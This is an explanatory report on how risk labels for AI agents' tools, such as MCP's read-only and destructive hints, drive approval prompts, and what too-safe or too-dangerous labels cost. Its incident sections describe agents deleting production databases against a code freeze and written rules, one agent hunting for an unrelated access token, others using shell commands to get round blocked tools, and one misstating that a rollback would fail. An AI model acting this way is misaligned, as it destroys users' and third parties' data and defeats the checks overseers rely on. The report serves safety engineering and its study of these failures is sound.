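# The costs of labeling an AI agent's tools too safe or too dangerous

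## What a tool's risk label does and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software as well as write text. It acts by calling tools, which are functions that read or change something outside the conversation, such as a file, a database or an email account. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard introduced in November 2024. An MCP server offers tools, and a host (the application that runs the agent) forwards the agent's calls to it. The host also decides whether to ask the user first.

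Some hosts base that decision on a risk label, a short statement attached to the tool about what it can do. The two labels that matter most are "read-only" and "destructive". A destructive tool can make a change that is hard or impossible to undo, such as deleting data, sending a message or moving money.

### One call, from request to approval

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out some old files. The host has a list of tools from the server, each with a name, a description, an input schema and perhaps some annotations, which is MCP's term for risk labels. The model reads the descriptions, picks `delete_file` and writes a call that includes a file path. Before sending the call to the server, the host checks the tool's annotations, finds "destructive", and asks the user to allow or refuse the deletion in a dialog. If the model had picked `list_files`, which is labeled read-only, the host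 would have sent the call without asking the user.

A gate is any check that a call must pass before it runs, and an approval prompt is a gate that asks a person. ChatGPT's developer mode has an approval prompt that works much like the one in the example. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, ChatGPT follows the read-only annotation, treats every tool without it as a write action, and by default asks for confirmation before write actions.

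Most hosts do less than this. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced an ordinary tool call through the source code of 41 popular open-source hosts and developer kits. By default, 32 had no approval step. Seven prompted before ordinary calls, although one, VS Code, skipped the prompt for tools marked read-only. One left the decision to a language model, and another, Codex CLI, based it on the annotations. The harm from a wrong label therefore occurs in the minority of hosts that act on labels.

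### The four MCP hints

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines four true-or-false annotations about a tool's behavior. The meanings, defaults and typical uses below come from a post on the MCP blog.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | What a host can do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation dialog |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding | true | Show a warning first |
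| `idempotentHint` | A repeat call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | Retry safely after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities, beyond a closed domain | true | Check the output for untrusted content |

The destructive hint matters mainly when the read-only hint is false, since a read-only tool can't destroy anything. The defaults are cautious, so a tool with no annotations counts as one that may write, destroy and reach the outside world. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) found that developers often do fill in the fields, based on 98,291 tools on remote servers.

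All four are hints, and nothing in the protocol enforces them. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. While the annotations were still a proposal, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag that could not be trusted, and another participant, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. The compromise left each client to decide how much weight to give a hint. According to the same blog post, most clients trust a server because the user installed it and make no finer distinction.

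### Inferring a label

When the annotation is missing or the server is unknown, the host (or a registry, or a security scanner) can try to infer the label. The easiest evidence to check is the tool's name. *CapLite* (2026), a defense for agents built on small models, sorts tools by their verbs, so that "get", "list" and "search" suggest reading while "send", "delete" and "pay" suggest an effect. The tool's documentation gives more information. *POLAR* (2026) has a language model read the tool's description, draft statements about whether the tool's action can be reversed, and attach a numeric weight such as 0.95 to each. But descriptions can be wrong. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extracted 19,200 tools and found that 9.93% had descriptions that did not match their code. The code is the best evidence of the three, but it takes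 the most work to read because a tool's real effect may be several function calls away from where the developer registers the tool.

This evidence can't establish for certain that a tool is destructive, so it should be used to infer a probability, say 0.3. A host that must either prompt the user or not then needs a threshold, the probability above which it labels a tool dangerous. *POLAR*'s weights and similar scores are not always calibrated probabilities, but hosts can apply thresholds to them too. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) has a model score each tool call from 0 to 1 and uses thresholds of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.85 to separate low, medium, high and critical risk. The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is.

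### Two errors and their rates

Take 100 tools, of which 20 really are destructive and 80 are harmless. A labeler goes through them and produces this:

| | Label: safe | Label: dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Destructive tool (20)** | 5, under-labeled: calls run unchecked | 15, correct: the host prompts |
| **Harmless tool (80)** | 68, correct: calls run at once | 12, over-labeled: needless prompts |

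Under-labeling means giving a tool a safer label than its behavior warrants, and over-labeling means giving it a more dangerous one. The miss rate is the share of dangerous tools that the labeler treats as safe, here 5 of 20, or 25%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless tools that it treats as dangerous, here 12 of 80, or 15%.

It is easy to misread the two rates by forgetting that they have different denominators. A labeler that called everything safe would label 80 of the 100 tools correctly but have a miss rate of 100%. The false-alarm rate also differs from the share of "dangerous" labels that are wrong, which in the table is 12 of 27, or 44%. If only 5 of the 100 tools were destructive and both rates stayed the same, about four in five "dangerous" labels would be wrong.

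Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. It might catch three of the five missed tools and wrongly flag another 20 harmless ones, which would lower the miss rate to 10% and raise the false-alarm rate to 40%. Shi and colleagues found the same trade-off when they changed only the wording of a question. They gave a language model 400 pairs of tool description and code, 197 of them mismatched. When they asked whether each pair was consistent, the model missed 104 of the mismatches (53%) and wrongly flagged 4 of the 203 good pairs (2%). When they asked whether each pair was *in*consistent, it missed none and wrongly flagged 53 (26%). Their question concerned mismatches rather than destructiveness, but a labeler built on a language model would probably show similar swings.

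A labeler can also make both kinds of error, missing destructive tools and flagging tools that are not destructive. Yao and colleagues wrote a rule-based extractor that flagged tools based on destructive verbs, existing annotations, warnings in the description and signs of a confirmation step. In 40 code repositories that they checked in full, it missed 265 of 319 destructive tools, or 83%. It did not recognize about half of those 265 as tools at all. In a separate sample of 366 flagged tools, 97 were not destructive.

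A risk label can be wrong because a developer left a field unset. Taylor's *Quick Fix* describes an MCP server whose tools only fetched articles from a blogging site, yet ChatGPT listed every one as a write tool because Taylor had not set the read-only hint. The same omission can instead understate a tool's risk in a library whose defaults reverse MCP's. Zitnik Lab's *Source code for tooluniverse.tool_defaults* sets read-only to true and destructive to false by default, which suits database queries. A developer who added a deleting tool there and forgot both fields would give it a safe label.

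All these counts assume that somebody knows which tools are destructive, but people disagree about borderline cases. The Model Context Protocol documentation contrasts destructive updates with "only additive" ones. OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* tells developers to set the destructive hint when the outcome is irreversible or difficult to reverse. Sending an email only adds a message but can't be undone, so it is arguably not destructive under the first wording but is under the second. This report follows the second, defining destructive as hard or impossible to undo. When two human annotators checked the labels behind the Yao study, they agreed with the language models on 51 of the 56 tools they felt sure about. In all five disagreements, the models had labeled an action destructive that the humans thought was reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

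### A wrong label and a wrong decision

A risk label applies to a tool, but the decision to prompt the user concerns one call, so a correct label can still lead to a nearly useless prompt. Yao and colleagues count a tool as destructive if *some* call to it can do irreversible harm, which is sensible because the label has to cover every future call. By that definition, `delete_file` is destructive. But when a user asks the agent to delete one scratch file, a prompt to confirm the deletion protects little. An under-labeled tool, meanwhile, may run a thousand times before anyone passes it an argument that does damage.

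A miss rate or false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts tools or calls. A count of tools weights each tool equally, however often agents use it. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, used a language model to sort 177,436 public tools by whether they perceive, reason or act. The tools that act made up 36% of the tools but 65% of the downloads. Downloads are only a proxy for calls, and many of the tools that act edit files rather than destroy anything. Still, a labeler with a low miss rate across a registry could be wrong about a tool that accounts for a large share of calls.

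*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* reports error rates for individual cases on AgentDojo, a test environment in which malicious instructions are used to try to hijack an agent. The paper's own method missed 4% of risky cases and flagged 37% of benign ones. A rival method, Sentinel, missed 5% and flagged 90%. The miss rates are similar, but a user would quickly notice Sentinel's additional false alarms.

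### A tool that runs any SQL statement

A tool's label describes its individual calls least well when the tool's argument is itself a program. For example, `run_sql` passes any statement to a database, including `SELECT name FROM customers`, which reads a list of names, and `DROP TABLE customers`, which deletes the table. If the tool is labeled "read-only", the deletion runs without approval. If it is labeled "destructive", the label is accurate, but every harmless query also requires approval. If 95 of every 100 statements are reads, that means 95 unnecessary prompts. Moving the threshold or gathering better evidence about the tool does not help, because what the tool can do is already known.

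When a single tool can do both safe and dangerous things, a host can judge each call instead of the whole tool. VS Code does this for its terminal tool, which can run any command. According to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, common read-only commands run automatically, while `rm` and `del` need approval. A compound command runs automatically only if a rule allows each of its parts and no rule requires approval for any of them. VS Code warns that this is a convenience and not a security boundary, because obfuscated commands can get past the rules. Judging SQL calls would be similarly difficult, since a `SELECT` in PostgreSQL can call a function that writes data. Judging calls replaces one inference about the tool with many inferences about its arguments, and each can be a miss or a false alarm. Some hosts also don't offer this option for every tool. According to Zed's *tool permissions*,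 the Zed editor lets users approve terminal commands by pattern, but an MCP tool only as a whole.

The other solution is to split the tool. OpenAI's *Define tools* advises developers to separate reads from writes, and to split operations whose safety risks or confirmation requirements differ. A `query_database` tool on a connection without write permission can carry an accurate read-only label, and a separate `modify_database` tool can carry the destructive one. If the first connection allowed writes, nothing would guarantee that `query_database` only reads. The labeler must also distinguish reads from writes. *AgentFlow* (2026), which analyzes agents' source code for risky paths from prompt to tool, raised false alarms on seven read-only SQL operations.

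### A tool that only reads private data

A tool called `search_emails` searches the user's mailbox and returns the matching emails. It changes nothing, so `readOnlyHint` is true. OpenAI's guidance allows `openWorldHint` to be false for a tool that stays within a bounded private account. Both hints are then accurate and set to their most reassuring values, but a host that skips the confirmation dialog for read-only tools will still give the model a salary letter or a password-reset link.

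Whether a tool does harm depends on what else the agent can do. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". An attacker who controls one web page or calendar entry can plant instructions in it, and an agent with all three capabilities may follow them, read the mailbox and send the contents out. The blog post on MCP's hints gives `search_emails` as an example of a tool that is neither safe nor dangerous in isolation.

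If "safe" means that a tool changes nothing, `search_emails` belongs among the correct "safe" labels in the two-by-two table. The host makes the mistake when it treats "changes nothing" as "harmless". Fixing this requires a separate label for what a tool exposes. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) uses a model to label each tool's action separately from its sensitivity and privacy, so a tool can be labeled as both reading and sensitive. GitHub and OpenAI ran into such gaps in production and wrote a draft proposal to add trust and sensitivity annotations to MCP. With those annotations, a host could let `search_emails` run without approval in a session that has no way to send anything out, and require approval once the agent also has a tool for posting to the web.

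## What it costs when a destructive tool is labeled read-only

Suppose a host never asks before running `delete_records`, because somebody labeled the tool read-only. Usually nothing bad happens, since the user wanted the records gone and would have clicked "allow" anyway. The label does harm only on the occasional call that the user would have stopped. Its cost per call is therefore a product of three numbers:

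cost of a miss = chance that the call is unwanted × loss if it runs × catch rate of the skipped gate

An unwanted call is one the user would refuse if they understood its effects. A gate's catch rate is the share of harmful calls reaching it that it stops.

An example with invented numbers shows where the third factor comes from. An agent calls `delete_records` 500 times a month, one call in 1,000 is unwanted, and an unwanted call loses $4,000 on average. With no prompt, the expected loss is $4 per call. A prompt with a catch rate of 75% would prevent $3 of that. The label only decides whether the prompt appears, so the wrong label costs $3 per call, or $1,500 a month. The user would lose the other $1 per call even with the correct label.

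| Catch rate of the prompt | Expected loss per call with the prompt | Expected loss per call without it | Cost of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0.40 | $4.00 | $3.60 |
| 75% | $1.00 | $4.00 | $3.00 |
| 50% | $2.00 | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| 10% | $3.60 | $4.00 | $0.40 |
| 0% | $4.00 | $4.00 | $0.00 |

So labeling a destructive tool read-only adds only the harm that the gate would have prevented, which can be much less than the whole loss. If the gate is weak, the tool is just as dangerous, but a better label can't prevent much harm until somebody improves the gate.

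Catch rates of zero are common because most of the hosts that Yao and colleagues examined have no approval step by default. Users also turn prompts off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. In 31 reports, a few of which also involved automatic approval, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews a coding agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, a catch rate of about 83%. A human reviewer's catch rate depends on attention, so approval fatigue lowers it.

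Multiplying averages can mislead if the gate catches large and small losses at different rates. Suppose that, of ten unwanted calls, nine delete scratch files worth $10 each and one deletes a customer table worth $10,000. A reviewer who stops every call except the table deletion has a catch rate of 90% but prevents less than 1% of the loss. When losses are this uneven, the third factor should be the share of the *loss* that the gate prevents.

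The gate also has to prevent the harm, not just block one call. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which agents could use the shell to get around a host's rules. For instance, when the host blocked its built-in deletion tool, some agents deleted the file with the `rm` command instead. A prompt on the built-in tool would not have prevented those deletions, so a wrong label on it would have made no difference.

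### How often agents make changes nobody asked for

The first factor is hard to measure because it requires knowing what the user had authorized. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) addresses this with SABENCH, a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list, written in advance, of the changes the user has allowed. A program compares the agent's changes with the list and counts any that aren't on it as "collateral damage", even if the agent finished the task.

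The researchers ran 11 models on every task, for a total of 2,211 runs. Collateral damage occurred in 15.2% of them. In 7.6% of all runs, somebody outside the workspace could see the damage, such as a customer who received a stray reply. Even among successful runs, 12.8% included an unauthorized change.

This rate does not represent everyday use, because every task contains a deliberate trap, and an ordinary week of office work contains far fewer. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but the mailbox holds two emails from Alice with that subject. The safe response is to ask which one to forward, and the models had instructions to ask when a request was ambiguous. They still made a change without asking in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks. The rate was 8.4% on tasks with other traps, which included look-alike emails, meetings with outside guests, and linked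 tickets that the user hadn't mentioned.

The 15.2% figure can't go straight into the formula either, because it is a share of runs, and a run can include many calls. It also measures only whether a change was authorized, so an unnecessary comment on an internal ticket counts the same as a confidential email to the wrong person.

SABENCH is more useful for showing how much the first factor, the chance that a call is unwanted, varies. Gemini 3.1 Pro caused collateral damage in 5.5% of runs and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 25.9%, although both completed most of the tasks. Newer models have replaced many of the 11 tested, but the spread matters more here than the ranking. Collateral damage was also about twice as common when the target belonged to a series or thread, or had related records in another tool, as when it stood alone or only had outside recipients. The chance of an unwanted call therefore depends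 not only on the tool but also on the model and the situation, which a label on the tool can't reflect.

There is less evidence for everyday coding. Anthropic drew its 52 dangerous actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. It says the set is small because the agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody has to capture and label the attempt. That suggests a rate far below SABENCH's, but Anthropic doesn't give the total number of actions needed to calculate it.

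### What sets the size of the loss

The cost depends most on whether the damage can be undone. The user could not recover everything in 40% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could determine whether recovery was possible. The loss was total in 23% and partial in 17%, such as work not yet saved to version control. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair, often with a single command. People seldom post about files they restored quickly, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower.

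Whether an action can be undone may depend on how it is performed. Railway, a cloud hosting company, gave customers 48 hours to restore a volume (the disk that holds a database) if they deleted it in the web dashboard. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on the company's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on April 13, 2026. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the programming interface (API) was immediate and permanent. By May 1, Railway (2026) had extended the 48-hour window to the API. The extension didn't require any change to the call's name or arguments, but it made the label "destructive" debatable, when it had been plainly right two weeks earlier.

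The next factor is the number of records or people affected, although a count is only a rough guide to value. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's allegation about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If the figures are right, the agent deleted more than 450 files a second, too fast for anyone watching to intervene. The severity of such a loss depends on how many of the files a program can regenerate, since one irreplaceable file can be worth more than all the rest.

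Some losses grow because the agent repeats the mistake before anyone notices. Suppose an agent is about to email the wrong invoice to 200 customers, one at a time. With no approval prompt, all 200 go out. With a prompt before each email, suppose the reviewer has a 50% chance of catching the error. If they judge every email afresh and stop the job at the first catch, only one wrong invoice goes out on average. But a reviewer who approves the first email because they misunderstand the job will probably approve the other 199 too. If the first decision settles all 200, the average is 100 wrong invoices. Even an unreliable reviewer can therefore prevent much of the damage from a repeated error, provided that the reviewer's own mistakes don't repeat too.

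Agents often don't warn users when something goes wrong. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as though nothing had happened. Most users (83%) noticed the harm at once, but 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware, mostly in cases where security researchers documented silent credential theft. These last two figures are probably too low for agents in general, because someone has to discover an incident before it can appear in a public report.

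Finally, the loss may fall on people who never used the agent. In one of Anthropic's examples, adapted from its internal incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to a colleague. A host that counts only its own user's losses will set the second factor too low for any tool that acts on shared systems or contacts outsiders.

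### What happened in the documented incidents

In the incidents below, destructive actions ran without an effective check. A false read-only label creates the same situation, so the incidents are evidence of the harm such a label can cause, although none is known to have started with one.

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds and runs software. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which barred changes to the live system, and had told the agent not to proceed without his approval. The published accounts mention no risk label on the database command. The protection consisted of instructions that the agent ignored and the software did not enforce.

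A permission prompt would very likely have helped, because Lemkin had just forbidden all changes and a request to alter the live database would have stood out. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data anyway, so the loss was smaller than it first seemed. The Stack noted that Replit's documentation already described rollbacks as covering database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with automatic separation of development and production databases and a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes without risk to live code.

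Alexey Grigorev's case is much less favorable to prompts. Grigorev, who runs an online course platform, describes it under the name alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure and lists what it manages in a state file. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began building duplicates. He asked the agent to delete the duplicates, then gave it an archive containing the old state file. The agent unpacked the archive, and Terraform's list now described the real platform. The agent said it would run `terraform destroy` because this would be cleaner than deleting items one by one. Grigorev thought that "looked logical" and let it go ahead. The command removed the database, the network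 and the automatic snapshots, along with two and a half years of students' work.

The name `terraform destroy` already made the danger clear, so a "destructive" label would have added nothing, and Grigorev would probably have approved a prompt asking whether to run the command. He was wrong about what it would destroy. A prompt that listed the production database among the targets might have stopped him. Grigorev seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since he now reviews every Terraform plan by hand and runs the commands himself. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see and restored the data after 24 hours.

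Two months later an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, running in the code editor Cursor, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It hit a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a deletion command directly to Railway's API. The volume was the production one, and the command deleted it and its backups in nine seconds.

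In this case, the agent wrote the API request as a shell command instead of using a deletion tool, so even perfect labels on the fixed set of tools in Railway's MCP server would have made no difference. The only label that applied was whatever Cursor attached to its shell, which has the same problem as `run_sql` because it can do almost anything. The agent also ignored written rules against destructive actions.

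If a prompt had shown the command, there would have been a fair chance of a refusal, because Crane had not asked for any deletion and the command contained the word `volumeDelete`. But the command identified the volume only by a string of characters and did not mention production. The agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and a hurried reviewer could have made the same guess.

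The rental firms bore much of the damage. They had no record of the customers who arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. According to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway later recovered the full database. The final loss was several days of disruption rather than the three months of data that had seemed lost.

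Anthropic's incident log contains less dramatic events of the same kind. Agents deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a production database. In an example adapted from the log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A confirmation prompt that mentioned the shared server would give the user a good chance to object.

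In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the deletion or other risky change but mistook something the user had said earlier for permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorize overwriting a repository's history. Even a perfect label wouldn't prevent this error, because it describes the tool and can't show what the user agreed to.

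### Whether backups and narrow credentials make labels unimportant

All three deleted databases were recovered. One could therefore object that nobody needs to worry about labels if a company keeps good backups and gives its agents only the access they need, because an unwanted call then can't do much harm.

This is largely right for deletions and overwrites inside a well-run system. If a backup reduces the loss in the `delete_records` example from $4,000 to $150 of somebody's time, the wrong label costs about 11 cents per call instead of $3. A credential that can't reach production also reduces the loss, by confining the damage to test data. Anthropic relies on this reasoning when it lets its agent edit files inside a project without consulting the classifier, since the user can review the edits afterwards through version control.

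Zhong and colleagues took the idea further with YoloFS, a file system that sets an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three it did not, but the user could still reject the changes. With such a file system, a false "read-only" label on a tool that edits local files would do very little harm.

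Backups and credentials often give less protection than their owners believe. PocketOS kept backups in the volume that the agent deleted, and Grigorev's snapshots disappeared with his database. Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"), reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season, and that the show then could not air. An untested backup should therefore reduce the estimated loss by less than its owner expects.

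Users can also misjudge what a credential allows. Crane had created the PocketOS token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. He wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers. Abdelwahab replied that tokens restricted to one workspace or project did exist, but admitted that the process for creating them hadn't made the choice obvious.

Amazon had a comparable problem in December 2025, when a cost-reporting service went down after an engineer used its coding agent, Kiro. According to The Decoder, Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. That may well be true, and it is a reason not to rely on roles alone for safety. An agent may also look for broader access. In another of Anthropic's examples,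 an agent hit a login error and started searching configuration files for other tokens.

Even perfect backups can't undo effects outside the system. For example, restoring the sender's mailbox doesn't remove a sent message from the recipient's. Narrow credentials help only a little, because an agent that answers customers must be able to write to them. Limiting it to known addresses would prevent some mistakes, but the agent could still send one customer's details to another.

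Leaks of secrets made up 17% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues classified. The owner of a leaked password can change it to prevent further use, but can't take back anything an intruder has already copied. For this reason YoloFS, which is built around undoing changes, still prompts the user before an agent reads a sensitive file. Narrow credentials also help, because an agent can't leak a secret it can't read.

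If a host treats `send_payment` as read-only, even a complete backup of the user's computer won't reduce the loss from a mistaken payment, because recovering the money depends on other people. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, describes the legal protections as murky when an AI agent makes a financial mistake. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) says that Google's Agent Payments Protocol can show what information each party to a disputed transaction received, but does not help a user whose agent bought something without approval. A spending limit caps the loss from each mistake, but money spent below the limit may still be gone.

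## What it costs when a harmless tool is labeled dangerous: lost time and disabled checks

Suppose a server mistakenly marks `search_tickets` as destructive, when the tool only looks up support tickets and changes nothing. OpenAI's Codex requires a person's approval for every call to a tool with a destructive annotation, even if the tool carries other hints too. If an agent working through a support queue calls `search_tickets` 200 times a day, someone has to read the prompt and click "allow" 200 times, with no gain in safety.

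To estimate the time lost, suppose that answering a prompt takes the user five seconds, that one prompt in ten interrupts other work that takes two minutes to get back into, and that the agent waits an average of 30 seconds for each answer.

| Cost | Calculation | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Answering prompts | 200 × 5 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Getting back to other work | 20 × 2 minutes | 40 minutes |
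| Agent standing idle | 200 × 30 seconds | 100 minutes |

The user loses about 57 minutes a day. At $60 an hour and 21 working days a month, that costs about $1,190 a month, not counting the agent's idle time. The under-labeled `delete_records` tool in the earlier example cost $1,500 a month. Each needless prompt costs only 28 cents, compared with $3 per deletion, but the agent makes 4,200 harmless calls a month and only 500 deletions. Most of the $1,190 comes from interrupting the user's other work, so the monthly cost falls to $350 if the user is only watching the agent.

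Data from real use suggest that most approval prompts are unnecessary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can act freely. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. An automated reviewer checked them instead and refused seven. If it judged correctly, users would have answered about 100 prompts for each action worth stopping.

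Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This is limited evidence that the approved actions were harmless, since people also approve prompts they haven't read. Auto mode relies on Anthropic's classifier instead of prompts. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, auto mode users ship about 25% more code changes, though some of that gap may exist because the busiest developers adopted auto mode first.

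### When nobody is there to approve

A permission prompt can hold up an agent for hours if the user has gone home. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and had three proposed code changes ready in the morning. Vorwerck (2026) presents this as a success story for auto mode in *Running auto mode in production*. Under manual approval, one needless prompt at 10:05 could have stopped the work for almost the whole night. Eliminating 199 of 200 needless prompts would save a user at the keyboard nearly all the clicking, but an overnight run would still stop at the remaining one.

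Vorwerck also reports that at Gusto, a payroll software company, work across several code repositories used to stall on requests for folder access. Anthropic chose which customers to feature, so these accounts don't show how common such stalls are. Trębacz and colleagues, however, say that Codex's default restrictions often make long background sessions impossible.

Sometimes the call fails. In *Codex CLI 0.125.0-alpha.3 cancels MCP tool calls*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user describes running Codex with its approval policy set to "never". Calls to MCP tools failed in both restricted sandbox modes, with a message that the user had cancelled them. The same call, a lookup, worked in the mode named "danger-full-access". This was a test version, and the cause may have been an ordinary bug. But anyone who needed the lookup to run unattended had a strong reason to remove the sandbox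 from everything else too.

### Work that moves to the shell

A warning can also change which tools an agent uses. In *Weighing the Envelope* (Han, 2026), a strong warning on a harmless status tool cut agents' use of it from 92.8% to 51.7% of runs, and the agents often did the job through the shell instead.

That warning told the model to inspect the tool's code before calling it, and to treat the tool as high-risk if it couldn't. A bare "destructive" hint would probably have less effect, and may never reach the model if only the host reads it. Still, using a shell command instead of a named tool matters because the command is harder to judge. A call to `collect_system_status` has a fixed purpose and few possible arguments, and anyone reading the log later can see what the agent was doing. A shell command that gathers the same information may be a long line of code, and a slightly different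 line could delete files.

When the agent runs a shell command instead of the status tool, the host also loses the tool's separate label and, as with `run_sql`, has to judge the command by its text. If the user has already told the host to allow most shell commands, the command runs without a prompt, even though the label was meant to add a check.

### How users relabel tools themselves

Few people would answer 200 prompts a day about `search_tickets`. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user can approve an action once or allow it from then on. If they permanently allow only `search_tickets`, they correct the label with one click. A broader permission causes problems because it also turns off prompts for other actions.

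A rule that lets an agent run shell commands without asking usually covers more than the commands the user has already approved. A rule that allows only `python3 report.py` doesn't help when the agent runs `python3 report_v2.py` a minute later, so to save the user any effort, a rule has to cover commands that nobody has seen yet. Claude Code offers to write such a rule after repeated approvals, and the rule can let the agent run any Python script or fetch any web address (UpGuard, 2026).

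UpGuard, a security company, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public repositories. Of these, 14.5% let the agent run any Python script without asking, and 22.2% let it use `rm`, the deletion command, with any arguments. The second most common permission, in 29% of files, was for `find`. It looks like a harmless search command, but it has an option that runs any other command on the files it finds, so the users who allowed it had probably labeled it too safe without knowing. Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule that denied anything. Developers normally keep these files out of shared repositories, so the sample may overrepresent careless developers.

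Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version in June 2026 had manually created a rule allowing shell commands. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules allowing interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. If those are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that lets almost anything run. The share with a manually created rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

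Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had, at least once, either used bypass mode, which skips the permission prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. This figure combines very different acts, because "don't ask again" might cover one family of commands, while bypass mode removes the prompts for all of them. A more telling figure is that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, although a small group of heavy users could account for many of those sessions.

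OpenAI found the same habits among its own staff. According to Trębacz and colleagues, a sizable minority of internal users allowed every command that begins with "python". One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts a second copy of Codex with its checks off.

All these figures predate August 14, 2026, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run, but those rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

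People approve more automatically as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures from Anthropic's study "Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice". New users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range, user interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of work steps. Anthropic thinks experienced users stop checking each step in advance and step in when something goes wrong. That works for a misguided code edit, but users can't interrupt a deletion that takes one second. The comparison may exaggerate how much individuals change, because people who dislike handing over control may never reach 750 sessions.

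### From one wrong label to no checks at all

These habits support a serious argument against cautious labels. A harmless tool labeled "destructive" adds prompts. The user gets tired of them without tracking which tools caused them, and looks for a setting that makes them stop. The easiest setting often covers every tool, so `delete_records` also runs unchecked, as if it had been labeled safe.

The size of this indirect cost depends on two things:

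indirect cost = rise in the chance that the user switches the gate off × harm that the gate was preventing on all other tools

Suppose the host has three tools like `delete_records`, and prompts with a catch rate of 75% prevent $1,500 of harm a month on each, or $4,500 in total. If the needless prompts for `search_tickets` make users 20 percentage points more likely to switch to bypass mode, the expected cost is $900 a month. This is in addition to the time lost by users who keep answering the prompts.

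If the prompts catch only 10% of unwanted calls, they prevent $600 a month in losses across the three tools, and the same rise in users switching them off costs $120. So if users approve everything blindly, little is lost when they turn the prompts off. The argument about disabled checks is strongest when prompts catch unwanted calls effectively but still annoy users.

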